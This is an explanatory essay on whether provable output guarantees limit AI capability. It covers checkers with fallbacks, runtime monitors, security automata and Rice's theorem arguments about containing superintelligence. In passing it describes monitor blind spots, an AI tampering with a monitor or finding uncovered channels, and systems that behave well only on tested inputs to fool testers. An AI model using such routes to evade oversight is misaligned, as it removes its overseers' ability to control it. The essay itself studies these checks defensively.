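# Do Hard Output Guarantees Limit the General Capability of AI Systems?

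## What a hard output guarantee is and why it is said to limit intelligence

A hard output guarantee is a rule that an AI system's outputs cannot break, whatever the model inside the system does. Software companies offer simple guarantees about the format of a model's answers, and control engineers build more demanding ones into avionics and pacemakers. Several writers on AI have argued that a system cannot be generally intelligent if people can prove in advance how it will behave. The dispute is over whether that is true and, if it is only partly true, which guarantees reduce capability and by how much.

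An everyday example of a hard output guarantee is an assistant that can only produce valid calendar entries. This is the lead example in OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a developer guide to the feature of the same name. The developer supplies a schema, a formal description of the fields an answer must have, which here are a name, a date and a list of participants. The model reads a sentence about Alice and Bob going to a science fair on Friday and returns an entry with those three fields filled in. OpenAI promises that the answer will fit the schema unless the model refuses the request on safety grounds or reaches its length limit and stops partway through. The developer's program has to handle both exceptions.

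The guarantee covers only what the schema specifies. The schema in this example requires only that the date be text, so "banana" would be valid. A developer can tighten the schema to require a properly formatted date, but the model could still give the date of the wrong Friday. OpenAI warns that these outputs can still contain mistakes, and that a model given input unrelated to the schema may invent something that fits.

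### Terms

A *hard guarantee* is an assurance that a stated property holds in every case its assumptions cover. A low measured failure rate, such as one format error in 1,000 outputs, is not a hard guarantee. An *output guarantee* is a hard guarantee about what the system emits, whether that is a text, a proof, an action, or a tool call (a request that the model sends to another program). An example is a guarantee that every response is a well-formed calendar entry. A *consequence guarantee* is a hard guarantee about what happens in the world after someone uses the output, for example that Alice will not miss the science fair. A guarantee about the calendar entry's format cannot ensure that she gets there.

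The *specification* is the precise statement of the property, which in the example is the schema. A *checker* is a program that accepts or rejects an output. It is *sound* if everything it accepts meets the specification, and *complete* if it accepts everything that does. The guarantee depends only on soundness, since a sound but incomplete checker rejects some good entries but never accepts a malformed one. The *fallback* is what the system does when no output passes, such as declining or taking an action that its designers already know is safe.

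*General capability* means the range of tasks a system can do and how well it does them.

### The recurring argument

The wording varies from author to author, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. General intelligence needs unrestricted computation. A generally intelligent system must be able to run, in effect, any program.
2. Nobody can prove in advance how an unrestricted computation will behave.
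3. So a system whose behaviour is provably constrained is not generally intelligent.

The claim about proof is based on Rice's theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every program, any non-trivial question about what the program computes. The philosopher Luciano Floridi has made a related conjecture that certainty and breadth of scope trade off in AI systems.

The oldest statement that seems to support the argument is Alan Turing's. He told the London Mathematical Society in 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (*Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, reprinted in *The Essential Turing*, 2004). In context, he was making a different point, in reply to people who thought machine intelligence impossible. Logicians had shown that for certain logical systems no machine can sort the provable formulas from the unprovable ones. A machine built for that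 job must therefore sometimes fail to answer, whereas a mathematician, the objection went, would look for new methods of proof and eventually find the answer. Turing asked for "fair play" and proposed letting the machine occasionally give a wrong answer instead of no answer, since human mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques. He then made the statement about infallibility and added that the theorems leave open how much intelligence a machine may show if it "makes no pretence at infallibility".

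Infallibility here means answering every question correctly. The theorems rule that out, but they allow a machine that never answers wrongly and sometimes stays silent, which is the kind of machine the objection started from. Turing treated the silence as a handicap, since he offered to trade it for errors, so the passage supports the weaker claim that a guarantee with a fallback has a disadvantage. The same lecture also describes a checker and a fallback. Turing wanted programmers to make his planned computer, the ACE, keep testing identities that ought to hold, and stop and display which check had failed. He also imagined a machine that rewrites its own instructions beyond recognition while perhaps still producing "results of the type desired when the machine was first set up".

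The physicist and software maker Stephen Wolfram makes the most sweeping modern version of the argument. In *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (2023), he starts from what he calls computational irreducibility, which means that the only way to find out what many systems will do, even ones with very simple rules, is to go through all their steps. If an AI's behaviour is irreducible, Wolfram argues, nobody can guarantee that it will "never do anything bad", and the only systematic way around this is to give up "the full power of computation". In a talk later that year, *How to Think Computationally about AI, the Universe and Everything* (2023), he said that if people constrain AIs to make them predictable, "we'll limit what they can do for us". He also told the magazine Reason, in the interview *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI*, that an AI restricted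 to what people can predict "can't do very much".

But Wolfram also makes two concessions that weaken the argument. First, he says that every irreducible system contains "pockets" of reducibility, particular features that people can predict for certain. In one of the grids of coloured cells he studies, for example, "The leftmost cell will always be black". That is a hard guarantee about the output of a system whose other cells nobody can foresee. Second, he thinks that brains specialise in "fundamentally shallow computations" and that ChatGPT, as it stood in early 2023, did little else. If so, human intelligence is poor evidence that general intelligence relies on irreducible computation. But AI agents now routinely write and run programs, so this second concession matters little today, and we can grant the premise that general intelligence needs unrestricted computation.

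In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) argues that as a system becomes more capable, it becomes more autonomous and humans have less control over it. He thinks the best achievable outcome is an equilibrium in which "we sacrifice some capability in return for some control", which yields "Safer AI" but never AI that is 100% safe. He sketches this relation as a pair of curves but offers no measurements for it. He does prove that no system can obey every possible order, because it violates the order "Disobey!" whether it complies or refuses. That proof covers one impossible specification and doesn't apply to one that outputs can meet, such as a calendar schema. He also focuses on the hardest case he can think of, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He grants that a fixed tic-tac-toe program is verifiable and fully controllable, and leaves the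 cases in between, which include nearly every system built so far, to future work.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, come closest to setting out the argument step by step. They see a trade-off between a system's intelligence and its predictability, and they hold that, strictly speaking, people can show safety only for systems that cannot run every program. They add their own argument that no simple algorithm can predict whether an intelligent system will act safely. If one existed, the system could run it on itself and know the result of its deliberation before deliberating, which they hold is impossible. They also raise a good objection to cruder versions of the argument. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program behaves like a calculator, yet people build reliable calculators. They think intelligence differs from calculation because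 deliberation has no shortcut.

### A checker behind the model

The simplest reply disputes neither premise. It places a sound checker after the generator, which can be anything, including a language model, ten thousand agents working together, or a program that nobody understands. The designers also choose in advance a fallback output *f* that meets the specification. On input *x*, the system emits the generator's output *G*(*x*) if the checker accepts it and *f* otherwise. The designers can prove that every output meets the specification without assuming anything about *G*, because a sound checker accepts only outputs that meet the specification and *f* was chosen to meet it.

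The guarantee depends on some ordinary engineering. Every output must pass through the checker, the checker must work as designed, and the specification must accept the fallback output, such as an empty entry. A timer must also trigger the fallback in case the generator or the checker never finishes.

Control engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists its usual parts as a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified, a monitor that watches for violations, and a backup controller that can take over. *S3A* (2012) describes the approach as "using simplicity to control complexity" and claims that the safety properties hold even if the complex controller is faulty or infected with malware.

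*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) went further and left the backup controller unverified as well. Its checker, called the decision module, always stores a sequence of commands that it has found safe to follow indefinitely, and replaces it only with another that passes the same test. If the first stored sequence is safe, the system therefore stays safe "regardless of the outputs" of both controllers. In simulations of F-16s steered by neural networks, two aircraft collided when the networks alone were in charge, but with the module in place, 15 aircraft crossed a circle and kept 1,500 feet apart. Because this guarantee covers the positions of the aircraft as well as the commands, it depends on an accurate model of how aircraft move, which the calendar does not need.

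Some researchers now advocate the same idea for far more capable systems. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes requiring a safety proof for each action an AI recommends, even if people can't understand how the AI works. Checking a proof takes little computation, and a valid proof holds whatever the motives of the AI that wrote it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large AI models, and advises against making the model itself the trusted core.

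The system around the generator can have a provable output property even if the generator can run any program and its behaviour is as unprovable as Wolfram supposes, so the conclusion of the recurring argument does not follow. The self-prediction argument of Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum does not apply to this case either, because an assistant behind a checker can predict that it will output a calendar entry and still have to compute which one.

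An assistant confined to calendar entries is hardly a general intelligence, as a defender of the argument might say, but that is because of the particular rule it follows. A schema with a single free-text field is just as hard a guarantee, and almost any answer fits inside it. At the opposite extreme, Mehmood and colleagues point out that a decision module that rejects everything counts as correct, so safety alone is trivial to achieve. We can therefore infer very little about a system's capability from the existence of a guarantee alone. The effect on capability depends on which properties a checker can verify and what verifying them requires.

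### Reach and cost

A checker can only test an output against a precisely stated property, using the information available when the output appears. The two camps disagree less about this than they appear to. Wolfram's first listed difficulty is deciding what "anything bad" means. Tegmark and Omohundro want AI that provably never lies, escapes or invents bioweapons, but they would start with properties that are much easier to write down, such as that nobody gets into a computer without valid credentials.

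A hard output guarantee can limit a system in four ways. First, the rule itself forbids some good outputs. For example, a calendar schema that requires exactly one date cannot represent a class that meets every second Tuesday. Second, an incomplete checker rejects some good outputs that meet the rule. Third, enforcement can change how the model generates outputs if designers apply the rule during generation or train the model to follow it. OpenAI's feature, for example, fills in fields in the order the schema lists them, so a schema that puts the final answer before the working makes the model produce the answer first. Fourth, checking takes computing time. In the aircraft system, the module must work out where each proposed sequence leads before accepting it, and it flies the stored plan if time runs out, so slow checking can also cause good outputs to be rejected.

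In a made-up example, a model with no guarantee solves 80 of 100 tasks. The rule forbids 4 of the 80 right answers, and the checker wrongly refuses 6 of the remaining 76, so 70 are left. This assumes that the model gets one attempt per task and writes exactly as it did before. A second attempt might recover a few tasks. A better checker could recover the 6 without any change to the rule, but the other 4 need a different rule. Of the 20 wrong answers, the checker stops those that break the rule and passes the rest, because an answer can meet the rule and still be wrong.

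In this example, seven-eighths of the right answers survive. If a stronger model solves 96 tasks without the guarantee and loses the same share, it still solves 84 with it, more than the weaker model solves without it. The guarantee would set a ceiling on intelligence only if the surviving share kept shrinking as models improved. That could happen if, for instance, stronger models wrote answers too long or too strange for the checker to verify. It need not happen for outputs that stay easy to check, such as calendar entries, which are no harder to check when a stronger model writes them.

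## Verifying any program versus enforcing a rule on one

The recurring argument rests on Rice's theorem, which rules out an algorithm that could verify the behavior of every possible program. People may still be able to prove properties of a particular program, and the theorem doesn't apply to a component that checks a program's actions as they happen. Much of the writing on AI safety treats these three tasks as the same.

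### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem is about semantic properties, which describe what a program does rather than how its code is written. "Never emits an invalid calendar entry" is a semantic property, while "has fewer than 100 lines" describes the code and can be checked by counting. A semantic property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem shows that, for any non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can correctly determine whether each possible program has it.

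The proof builds on an older result of Turing's, that no algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt or run forever. If such an algorithm existed, someone could use it to write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program and checks whether that program halts when given its own text. If the algorithm answers "halts", Contrary runs forever, and if it answers "runs forever", Contrary halts. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of whatever the algorithm answers, so the algorithm is wrong about Contrary.

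Rice's theorem follows in a few steps, shown here for the calendar property.

1. Suppose an algorithm, the Inspector, can tell for any program whether it ever emits an invalid calendar entry.
2. Take any program A and input *i* for which you would like to know whether A halts.
3. Write a new program T that first runs A on *i*, throws away the result, and then prints a calendar entry with no date.
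4. If A halts on *i*, T goes on to print the invalid entry. If A runs forever, T never reaches that instruction and prints nothing, so it never emits an invalid entry.
5. Give the text of T to the Inspector. Its answer settles whether A halts on *i*. No algorithm can settle that for every A and *i*, so the Inspector cannot exist.

Nobody has to run T. The same construction works for any other property that a silent, endless program has. Only step 3 changes, and it ends with the behaviour of some program that lacks the property. If a silent, endless program lacks the property, as with "answers every request", T ends with the behaviour of a program that has it, and the Inspector's two answers swap meanings.

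In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice (1953) states that no general method can extract any information from a program about what it produces. He then adds, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

### Containing a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used the same construction to argue that total containment of a superintelligent machine is impossible. They split the task into two functions. *Harm(R, D)* decides whether a program R, given data D about the state of the world, will harm humans. *Control(R, D)* blocks R if it will and runs it otherwise. Their program HaltHarm runs an arbitrary program T on an input I, then calls a routine that harms people. HaltHarm does harm if and only if T halts, so a *Harm* function that was right in every case would solve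 the halting problem.

To extend this result from arbitrary programs to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, and that its language includes at least one operation that harms humans. They conclude that no algorithm solves the containment problem and that people will have to accept an error rate that may be tiny but is never zero.

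That last conclusion depends on the paper's definition of containment. *Control* has to let R run whenever R is harmless, so in the terms used for checkers it must be complete as well as sound. A more cautious *Control* would block every program it could not clear. It would never let a harmful program through, but it would refuse some harmless ones. Rice's theorem permits this, but it doesn't determine how many harmless programs such a *Control* would refuse, which is the number that matters for capability.

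*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, points to a different weakness. It accepts the theorem but objects to the move from arbitrary programs to the one that engineers are building. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER answers the universality assumption by arguing that designers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, and that the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. It grants that complex programs may still be hard to predict in practice and may have unintended consequences.

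The suggestion about subroutines has held up poorly, because AI agents now spend much of their time running code they have just written, but the reply doesn't depend on it. Suppose a program takes any other program and an input, runs that program on the input, and doubles whatever whole number comes out. It can run any program, so it meets the universality assumption, and no algorithm can tell for every request whether it will finish. Yet a one-line proof shows that every number it prints is even. It also loses no ability, since anyone who wants the original answer can halve the result.

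So "no general system can provably have this property" doesn't follow from "no algorithm decides this for every program". Anyone can see that this program always outputs an even number, because its last instruction multiplies by two, even though no algorithm can recognise every program with that property.

Rice's theorem treats all non-trivial properties alike, so it cannot explain why some are easy to guarantee and others are hard. A defender of the argument could fairly object that evenness is a poor example because odd numbers aren't dangerous, but then the difficulty comes from the particular property being guaranteed.

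### How far particular cases go

Alfonseca and colleagues used the busy beaver game to illustrate how hard particular cases can get, but the example now counts against their argument. Among all Turing machines with *n* states that start on a blank tape and eventually halt, the winner is the one that leaves the most symbols or, in another version, runs the longest. No algorithm can find the winner for every *n*. In 2021 they noted that even for five states, researchers believed about 40 remaining machines would never halt but could not prove it.

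An online collaboration of mostly amateur mathematicians and programmers has now finished that case. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that the longest-running five-state machine that halts takes 47,176,870 steps. The proof determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. Because no universal method exists, the collaborators wrote a series of partial methods that each handle a large family of machines, then proved the remaining 13 cases individually. One of those 13 machines enters a loop only after more than 10^51 steps. Coq, a program that checks formal proofs, verified the whole argument.

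More time may not settle every case. Blanchard and colleagues believe that deciding whether even some six-state machines halt is a hard mathematical problem. Other researchers have built a 748-state machine, tiny by the standards of software, that halts only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other. If those axioms are consistent, they cannot prove that the machine runs forever.

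But an engineer who needs a guarantee can choose a program whose proof is easy. This is harder with a trained neural network, because engineers choose its architecture but training sets its billions of weights. In that respect, a network is more like the machines the busy beaver collaboration found than like a program someone wrote to be understood. That is a reason to keep the part that needs a proof outside the network.

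### Systems that rewrite themselves

A choice made at the start may not last if the system can change its own code. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the impossibility argument to this case. He represents self-modification as a function Φ that turns a program's text into its successor's. A program keeps its status under Φ if it is safe both before and after the change, or unsafe both times. He proves that if Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and a couple of technical conditions hold, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it keeps its status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "keeps its status under Φ", which is also semantic and non-trivial.

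Gumbau Mezquita uses this to derive what he calls the Safety–Generality Dichotomy. It states that an algorithm can certify that a system will stay safe only once the system has stopped changing what it computes, and that such a system is narrow.

The derivation has a gap. The dichotomy is about a system already known to be safe, but the theorem also covers programs whose safety is unknown, and its difficulty can come entirely from them. In his own worked example, "safe" means that a program returns an answer for every input, and the modification leaves a program that answers at most the input 0, so anyone who knows that the current program is safe can tell that the next one won't be. Choosing a rule that a program satisfies if it outputs nothing, such as "never emit an invalid entry", and a modification that leaves silent programs silent closes the gap. With that repair, no algorithm can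 decide, for every safe program, whether the modification will keep it safe.

Even so, the repaired result is about all programs, while a laboratory is working with a particular one. Suppose the doubling program may rewrite all of its code except the final doubling. It can keep changing forever and compute something new after each change, and it is still guaranteed never to print an odd number.

Gumbau Mezquita comes close to conceding this. He writes that if designers limit the permitted modifications to a fixed set, his theorem may not apply, though the system would lose some capacity for self-improvement. In the example, it loses the freedom to delete one multiplication. He could reply that a system with any part it cannot rewrite isn't fully general, but that would make his conclusion largely a matter of definition, and the definition would be odd. A fixed interpreter that can run any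 program always computes the same function, from a program and an input to a result, so it counts as narrow under the dichotomy. Yet elsewhere he treats the ability to express any computable function as what separates general intelligence from narrow AI.

### Machines that always halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept Rice's theorem and propose building systems from a small set of models and operations that provably have the desired property, combining them only in ways that preserve it. This can produce an unlimited number of systems with the property, without anyone having to check an arbitrary program for it.

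Their most practical design is a checker, which they call a judge function, with a fallback output. They also want every system to halt by construction. A single pass through a neural network always finishes, but an agent that calls the network in a loop may not, and the judge cannot evaluate an output that never arrives. A counter that stops the loop after a set number of steps solves this.

Melo and colleagues go further and claim that once a system is certain to halt, its other properties become decidable too. That holds if the inputs have a fixed length, because one can run the system on all 2^*L* possible inputs of *L* bits. They acknowledge that this is rarely feasible. For a request of 100 characters at eight bits each, it would take more than 10^240 runs.

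The claim is false if inputs can be of any length. Rice showed this at the end of his 1953 paper by proving his theorem again for functions that always return a value. For example, given any program A, we can write a second program that takes a number *n*, runs A for *n* steps, and prints an invalid calendar entry if A has halted by then and a valid one otherwise. The second program always halts, but to know that it never prints an invalid entry, we would have to know that A never halts.

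Gumbau Mezquita objects to Melo and colleagues that restricting systems to finite, halting machines only moves the difficulty elsewhere. He agrees that exhaustive search can settle any single finite configuration, though in the worst case it would take an infeasible amount of computation. But he argues that a self-modifying system might turn into any configuration next, so a guarantee would have to cover all of them. By a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950, no algorithm can even list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. He is right about the computation, but his argument about all configurations again moves from one program to every program. A laboratory needs a guarantee only for the configurations its own system can reach, and the output filter provides one without anybody examining them, as long as the system cannot rewrite the filter.

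Guaranteed halting provably limits what a programming language can express. A language in which every program terminates cannot express its own interpreter. Suppose it could. Then the language would contain a program I that takes the text of any program *p* and an input *x* and returns the number that *p* would return on *x*. It would also contain a program D that takes a text *p* and returns I(*p*, *p*) + 1. Let *d* be the text of D. Running D on *d* returns I(*d*, *d*) + 1. But I is an interpreter, so I(*d*, *d*) is the result of running D on *d*. The result would have to equal itself plus one, which is impossible for a number.

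An ordinary language escapes the contradiction because D, run on its own text, never finishes. A language with guaranteed termination has no such way out, so I cannot exist there. Yet I always terminates, and a competent programmer could write it in Python. The restriction therefore removes programs that are useful and harmless as well as the runaway ones. (Rina Panigrahy and Vatsal Sharan use a related self-referential construction in a theorem about systems that must answer correctly or abstain.)

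This restriction may matter less in practice. The language can still express an interpreter that runs *p* for a given number of steps and then returns either the answer or "out of time". Melo and colleagues suggest limits on the order of 2^80 steps, which would take 38 million years to reach at a billion steps a second. Coq, the proof checker from the busy beaver project, also accepts only functions that terminate, yet the collaborators used it to prove that a great many machines run forever.

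### The cost of checking every input

When inputs are bounded, verification is possible in principle, and the question is how long it takes. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) models an AI system as a policy that maps inputs to outputs, with a function that scores how harmful each output is. A policy is perfectly safe if all its outputs score zero. Yao proves that checking whether a policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete.

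A problem is in the class coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof. Here, a single input that leads to a harmful output proves that a policy is unsafe. A problem is coNP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Yao argues that verifying policies is this hard by turning a logical formula into a policy that is safe exactly when the formula is true under every assignment to its variables. Unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can verify every policy in time that grows only polynomially with the policy's size. Particular policies may still be easy to verify.

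It also doesn't follow that verification time must grow exponentially, though Yao describes it that way. Such claims usually rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) summarises as the claim that satisfiability problems take exponential time in the worst case. Solving a satisfiability problem means determining whether some assignment of true and false makes a formula true. A fast method for this could also determine whether a formula is true under every assignment, by testing whether its negation is ever true. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm found by its AI, together with a computer-checked proof. The algorithm solves satisfiability problems in less than exponential time when each clause of the formula has a fixed maximum length.

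Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis have therefore lost their premise, including any used to argue that verifying an AI system must take exponential time. Nothing has become faster in practice so far. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own parameters that the algorithm just tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The coNP-completeness result is unaffected, because whether P equals NP is still open.

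Yao anticipates the objection that worst cases are rare and replies that a capable AI will search for them. This reply confuses the worst input to a given system, which a hard guarantee must cover anyway, with the worst system that could be submitted to a verifier, which designers can choose not to build. The reply is stronger if an AI writes its own successor with the goal of passing inspection. In that case, the inspector can require a safety proof with each program, an approach known as proof-carrying code, and reject any program that lacks one.

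In Yao's model, harm depends only on the output, so a system can also score each output for harm before releasing it and withhold any that scores above zero. This takes much less computation than verifying the policy, because it needs only one evaluation per output, while verification must account for every possible input.

The same option avoids the limit described by another of Gumbau Mezquita's theorems, that a tester who observes only finitely many inputs can always be fooled by a system that behaves well on those inputs and badly on others. The theorem applies to testing in advance, but a filter does not have to predict which input will cause trouble, because it is still running when the input arrives.

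### What a monitor can enforce

Checking a single output is the simplest kind of enforcement. Agents take many actions in sequence, and some rules concern the order of those actions. The theory of which rules a monitor can enforce predates language models by decades.

A run is the sequence of actions that a program takes on one occasion. In *Defining Liveness* (1985), Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider distinguished two basic kinds of rule for runs, called safety properties and liveness properties. A violation of a safety property, such as "never delete the backup", happens at a definite moment, and nothing the program does afterward can repair it. A liveness property is one that a program can still satisfy no matter what it has done so far. An example is "every question eventually gets an answer", since an answer may still come however long a question has waited. Alpern and Schneider proved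 that every property of single runs is a combination of one safety property and one liveness property.

Schneider later worked out what a monitor can do with these in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). His monitor is a security automaton, a machine with a set of states that follows a program action by action. Before each action, it either moves to its next state and lets the action through or, if no move is available, stops the program.

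Take the rule that an assistant must not send any message after it has read a secret file. Two states are enough.

| State | Reads an ordinary file | Reads a secret file | Tries to send a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Allow, stay clean | Allow, become tainted | Allow, stay clean |
| Tainted | Allow, stay tainted | Allow, stay tainted | Stop the program |

Suppose the assistant reads Alice's calendar, writes to Bob that Friday works, opens the salary file, drafts a note and tries to send it. The automaton starts clean and stays clean through the message to Bob. It becomes tainted when the assistant opens the salary file, and drafting the note doesn't change its state. When the assistant tries to send the note, the automaton stops the program before the note goes out.

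This always works because the automaton lets messages through only while it is clean, and it becomes permanently tainted the first time a secret file is read. No message can therefore follow the reading of a secret file. The proof doesn't depend on how the assistant works, so it holds whether the assistant is a language model or a program written by an enemy. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it would break this rule if left alone, but the automaton needs only one bit of memory to enforce the rule on any of them.

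As with any checker, nothing may bypass the automaton. The proof also assumes that somebody has labelled the secret files correctly and that the assistant cannot tamper with the automaton's state. These are ordinary engineering problems, and people get them wrong, but they don't become undecidable when the assistant becomes more intelligent. (A more capable assistant may well be better at finding a channel that the automaton doesn't cover.)

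The rule also blocks harmless messages. After opening the salary file, the assistant can't even tell Bob that it is running late. The automaton stops exactly the runs that break the rule, so allowing this message would require a different rule.

Schneider showed that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. A monitor has to act on what has happened so far, and a failure to satisfy a liveness property never becomes final at any particular moment. "Every question gets an answer within ten seconds" is a safety property because the failure is final after ten seconds, but a monitor can't enforce it just by stopping the program, since that doesn't produce an answer. The system needs a fallback answer ready to send. Shields in reinforcement learning can similarly replace an agent's unsafe actions instead of only stopping the agent.

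### Monitors that edit

A monitor that stops every program at its first action is safe but useless, so researchers usually add a second requirement, called transparency. If a run already obeys the rule, the monitor must not change it in any way that matters.

In their 2005 paper "Edit Automata", Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker asked what a monitor could enforce under both requirements if it could do more than stop the program. Their monitors, called edit automata, can also suppress an action and let the program continue, or insert an action that the program didn't take. For the secret-file rule, an edit automaton could drop the forbidden note and let the assistant finish its other work.

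Editing also extends the range of enforceable rules beyond safety properties. Suppose the assistant must log every message it sends, and it normally writes the log entry just after sending. The run breaks the rule when the message is sent, but the next action may repair it. A monitor that can only stop the program must either stop it at that point, which may end a run that would have complied, or let the message go and risk that the entry is never written. An edit automaton can hold the message until the assistant writes the log entry and then release both in the original order, so a message that the assistant never logs is never sent.

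This works only if the assistant can continue while the monitor holds the message. If the assistant waits for Bob's reply before writing the log entry, Bob never gets the message and the assistant waits forever. The monitor has blocked a run that would have obeyed the rule. So an edit automaton can keep the guarantee and still reduce the program's capability if the program needs to see the effects of one action before taking the next.

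### Rules that compare several runs

Some of the rules people care about most concern how a program's possible runs compare with each other. Suppose the assistant may read the salary file and write to Bob, but its messages must not reveal anything about the salaries. It writes, "Let's meet on Friday." Whether this leaks anything depends on what it would have written if the salaries had been different. Bob can learn something from the word "Friday" if the assistant would have proposed Thursday for a lower figure, but he learns nothing if it would have proposed Friday regardless. The two cases can produce exactly the same run, so a monitor that observes only the actions in that run cannot tell them apart.

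Michael Clarkson and Schneider named such rules hyperproperties. An ordinary property classifies each run as good or bad on its own, while a hyperproperty classifies whole sets of runs. The standard example is noninterference, the rule that secrets must not influence what outsiders observe, which applies to the set of all runs that a program could produce with different secrets.

Engineers can still get the guarantee by enforcing a stricter rule about single runs, as the two-state automaton does. Messages sent before the assistant opens the salary file can't depend on its contents, and no messages go out afterwards. Dropping the forbidden messages silently is safer than stopping the program, because outsiders may be able to see it stop. If the assistant tries to send a message only when a salary exceeds some figure, whether it stops would then reveal whether the salary exceeds that figure.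 The stricter rule also blocks every harmless message after the file is opened, including those that would have been the same whatever the salaries were.

In 2010, Dominique Devriese and Frank Piessens introduced a less wasteful method called secure multi-execution. In its simplest form, the system runs two copies of the program. One copy gets the real salary file, and the system discards its messages to outsiders. The other gets a blank file, and the system sends its messages. Every message Bob receives comes from the copy without the salaries, so the wording can't depend on them, and nobody has to analyse the program. If the assistant's messages to Bob never depended on the salaries, he gets the same ones as before. The method roughly doubles the computation, and it can't help when a message is supposed to depend on the secret, as when the assistant sends the payroll to the company's accountant.

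## Systems that answer correctly or abstain

A monitor can stop an assistant from sending messages after the assistant has read the salary file, but it cannot check whether the messages are true. A much stronger guarantee is that a system never gives a wrong answer. A program that replies "don't know" to every question trivially meets this guarantee. The loss of capability depends on which questions the system has to decline and how common they are.

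### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no system can have all three of the properties in their title. Their definitions are strict:

- A system is *accurate* if, on every instance of its task, it either answers correctly or abstains. If it uses randomness, every answer it has some chance of giving must be correct.
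- People *trust* a system if they assume that it is accurate. They may have a proof, test results or both, and they may be mistaken.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every instance for which a human has a provably correct solution. A single instance that a person can solve and the system never can is enough to disqualify it.

The proof constructs such an instance. The task is to judge whether a program halts on every input, and the system, called A, can answer "always halts", "doesn't always halt" or "don't know". Suppose first that A always finishes and uses no randomness. Someone writes a program G that does the following:

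1. Run A on the text of G.
2. If A answers "always halts", run forever.
3. Otherwise, stop.

Like Contrary in the halting proof, G does the opposite of whichever definite answer A gives, so either answer would be wrong. If A is accurate, it must therefore answer "don't know", and then G halts. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can conclude that G always halts, but A cannot give that answer.

An actual AI system may use randomness or never finish, so the full proof replaces the call to A with an execution trace, a complete record of every step A took on one run. In this version, Panigrahy and Sharan give G two inputs, a program P and a trace T:

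1. Check that T is a valid record of A working on P. If it isn't, stop.
2. Check whether A's answer in T was "always halts". If it wasn't, stop.
3. Run P on the pair (P, T) and return the result with the word "Not" in front.

If A is accurate, G always halts. Steps 1 and 2 finish because a trace is a finite record and G only has to compare each line with A's code. G reaches step 3 only if A actually answered that P always halts. Since A is accurate, P halts, and therefore G does too.

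Now suppose that some run of A ended with the answer "always halts" for G itself, and let T* be the trace of that run. Give G the pair (G, T*). Both checks succeed, so step 3 runs G on (G, T*), which is the computation already under way, and puts "Not" in front of the result. No text equals itself with "Not" in front, so G can never return a result on this input, and A's answer was wrong. An accurate A therefore never gives that answer on any run, whatever its random choices. (Panigrahy and Sharan state this step for every system, but it needs the assumption of accuracy. An inaccurate A can answer "always halts", and G then calls itself forever.)

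The same method works for planning problems, because a program's successive states can serve as the positions in a puzzle whose goal is to reach a halting state. With some extra conditions on A, it also works for any non-trivial semantic property, including harmlessness. Suppose A reviews code for harmful behaviour. The method then constructs a program that submits its own code to A, does harm if A clears it, and otherwise does something innocent. An accurate A never clears the program, so the program never does harm, and people who trust A can prove that it is harmless. But nobody should want A to clear the program, because it would then do harm.

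### Time limits and probabilities

Panigrahy and Sharan address the objection that halting concerns unlimited running time, which no computer has, by adding a time limit. For any number of steps *T*, they write a program that runs A on the question of whether this same program will fail to halt within *T* steps. If A answers yes, the program stops at once. Otherwise it runs forever.

The program can stop only after A has answered that it won't stop within *T* steps. If A is accurate, any such answer is true, so the program doesn't stop within *T* steps. The length of this proof doesn't depend on *T*. But if A answered well before step *T*, the program would stop before then and the answer would be false. A must therefore abstain unless it runs for at least about *T* steps. If *T* is 10^18 and A runs at a billion steps a second, A needs about 32 years to reach a conclusion that a person can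 prove in a paragraph. Systems built to always halt, as Melo and colleagues propose, have the same limitation.

Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version for systems that may sometimes be wrong. If a randomised system answers "halts" on 70% of its runs, they treat 70% as its estimate of the probability that the program halts. They call the system calibrated if the true probability is always within 25 percentage points of this estimate, and they apply the same rule to the answer "does not halt".

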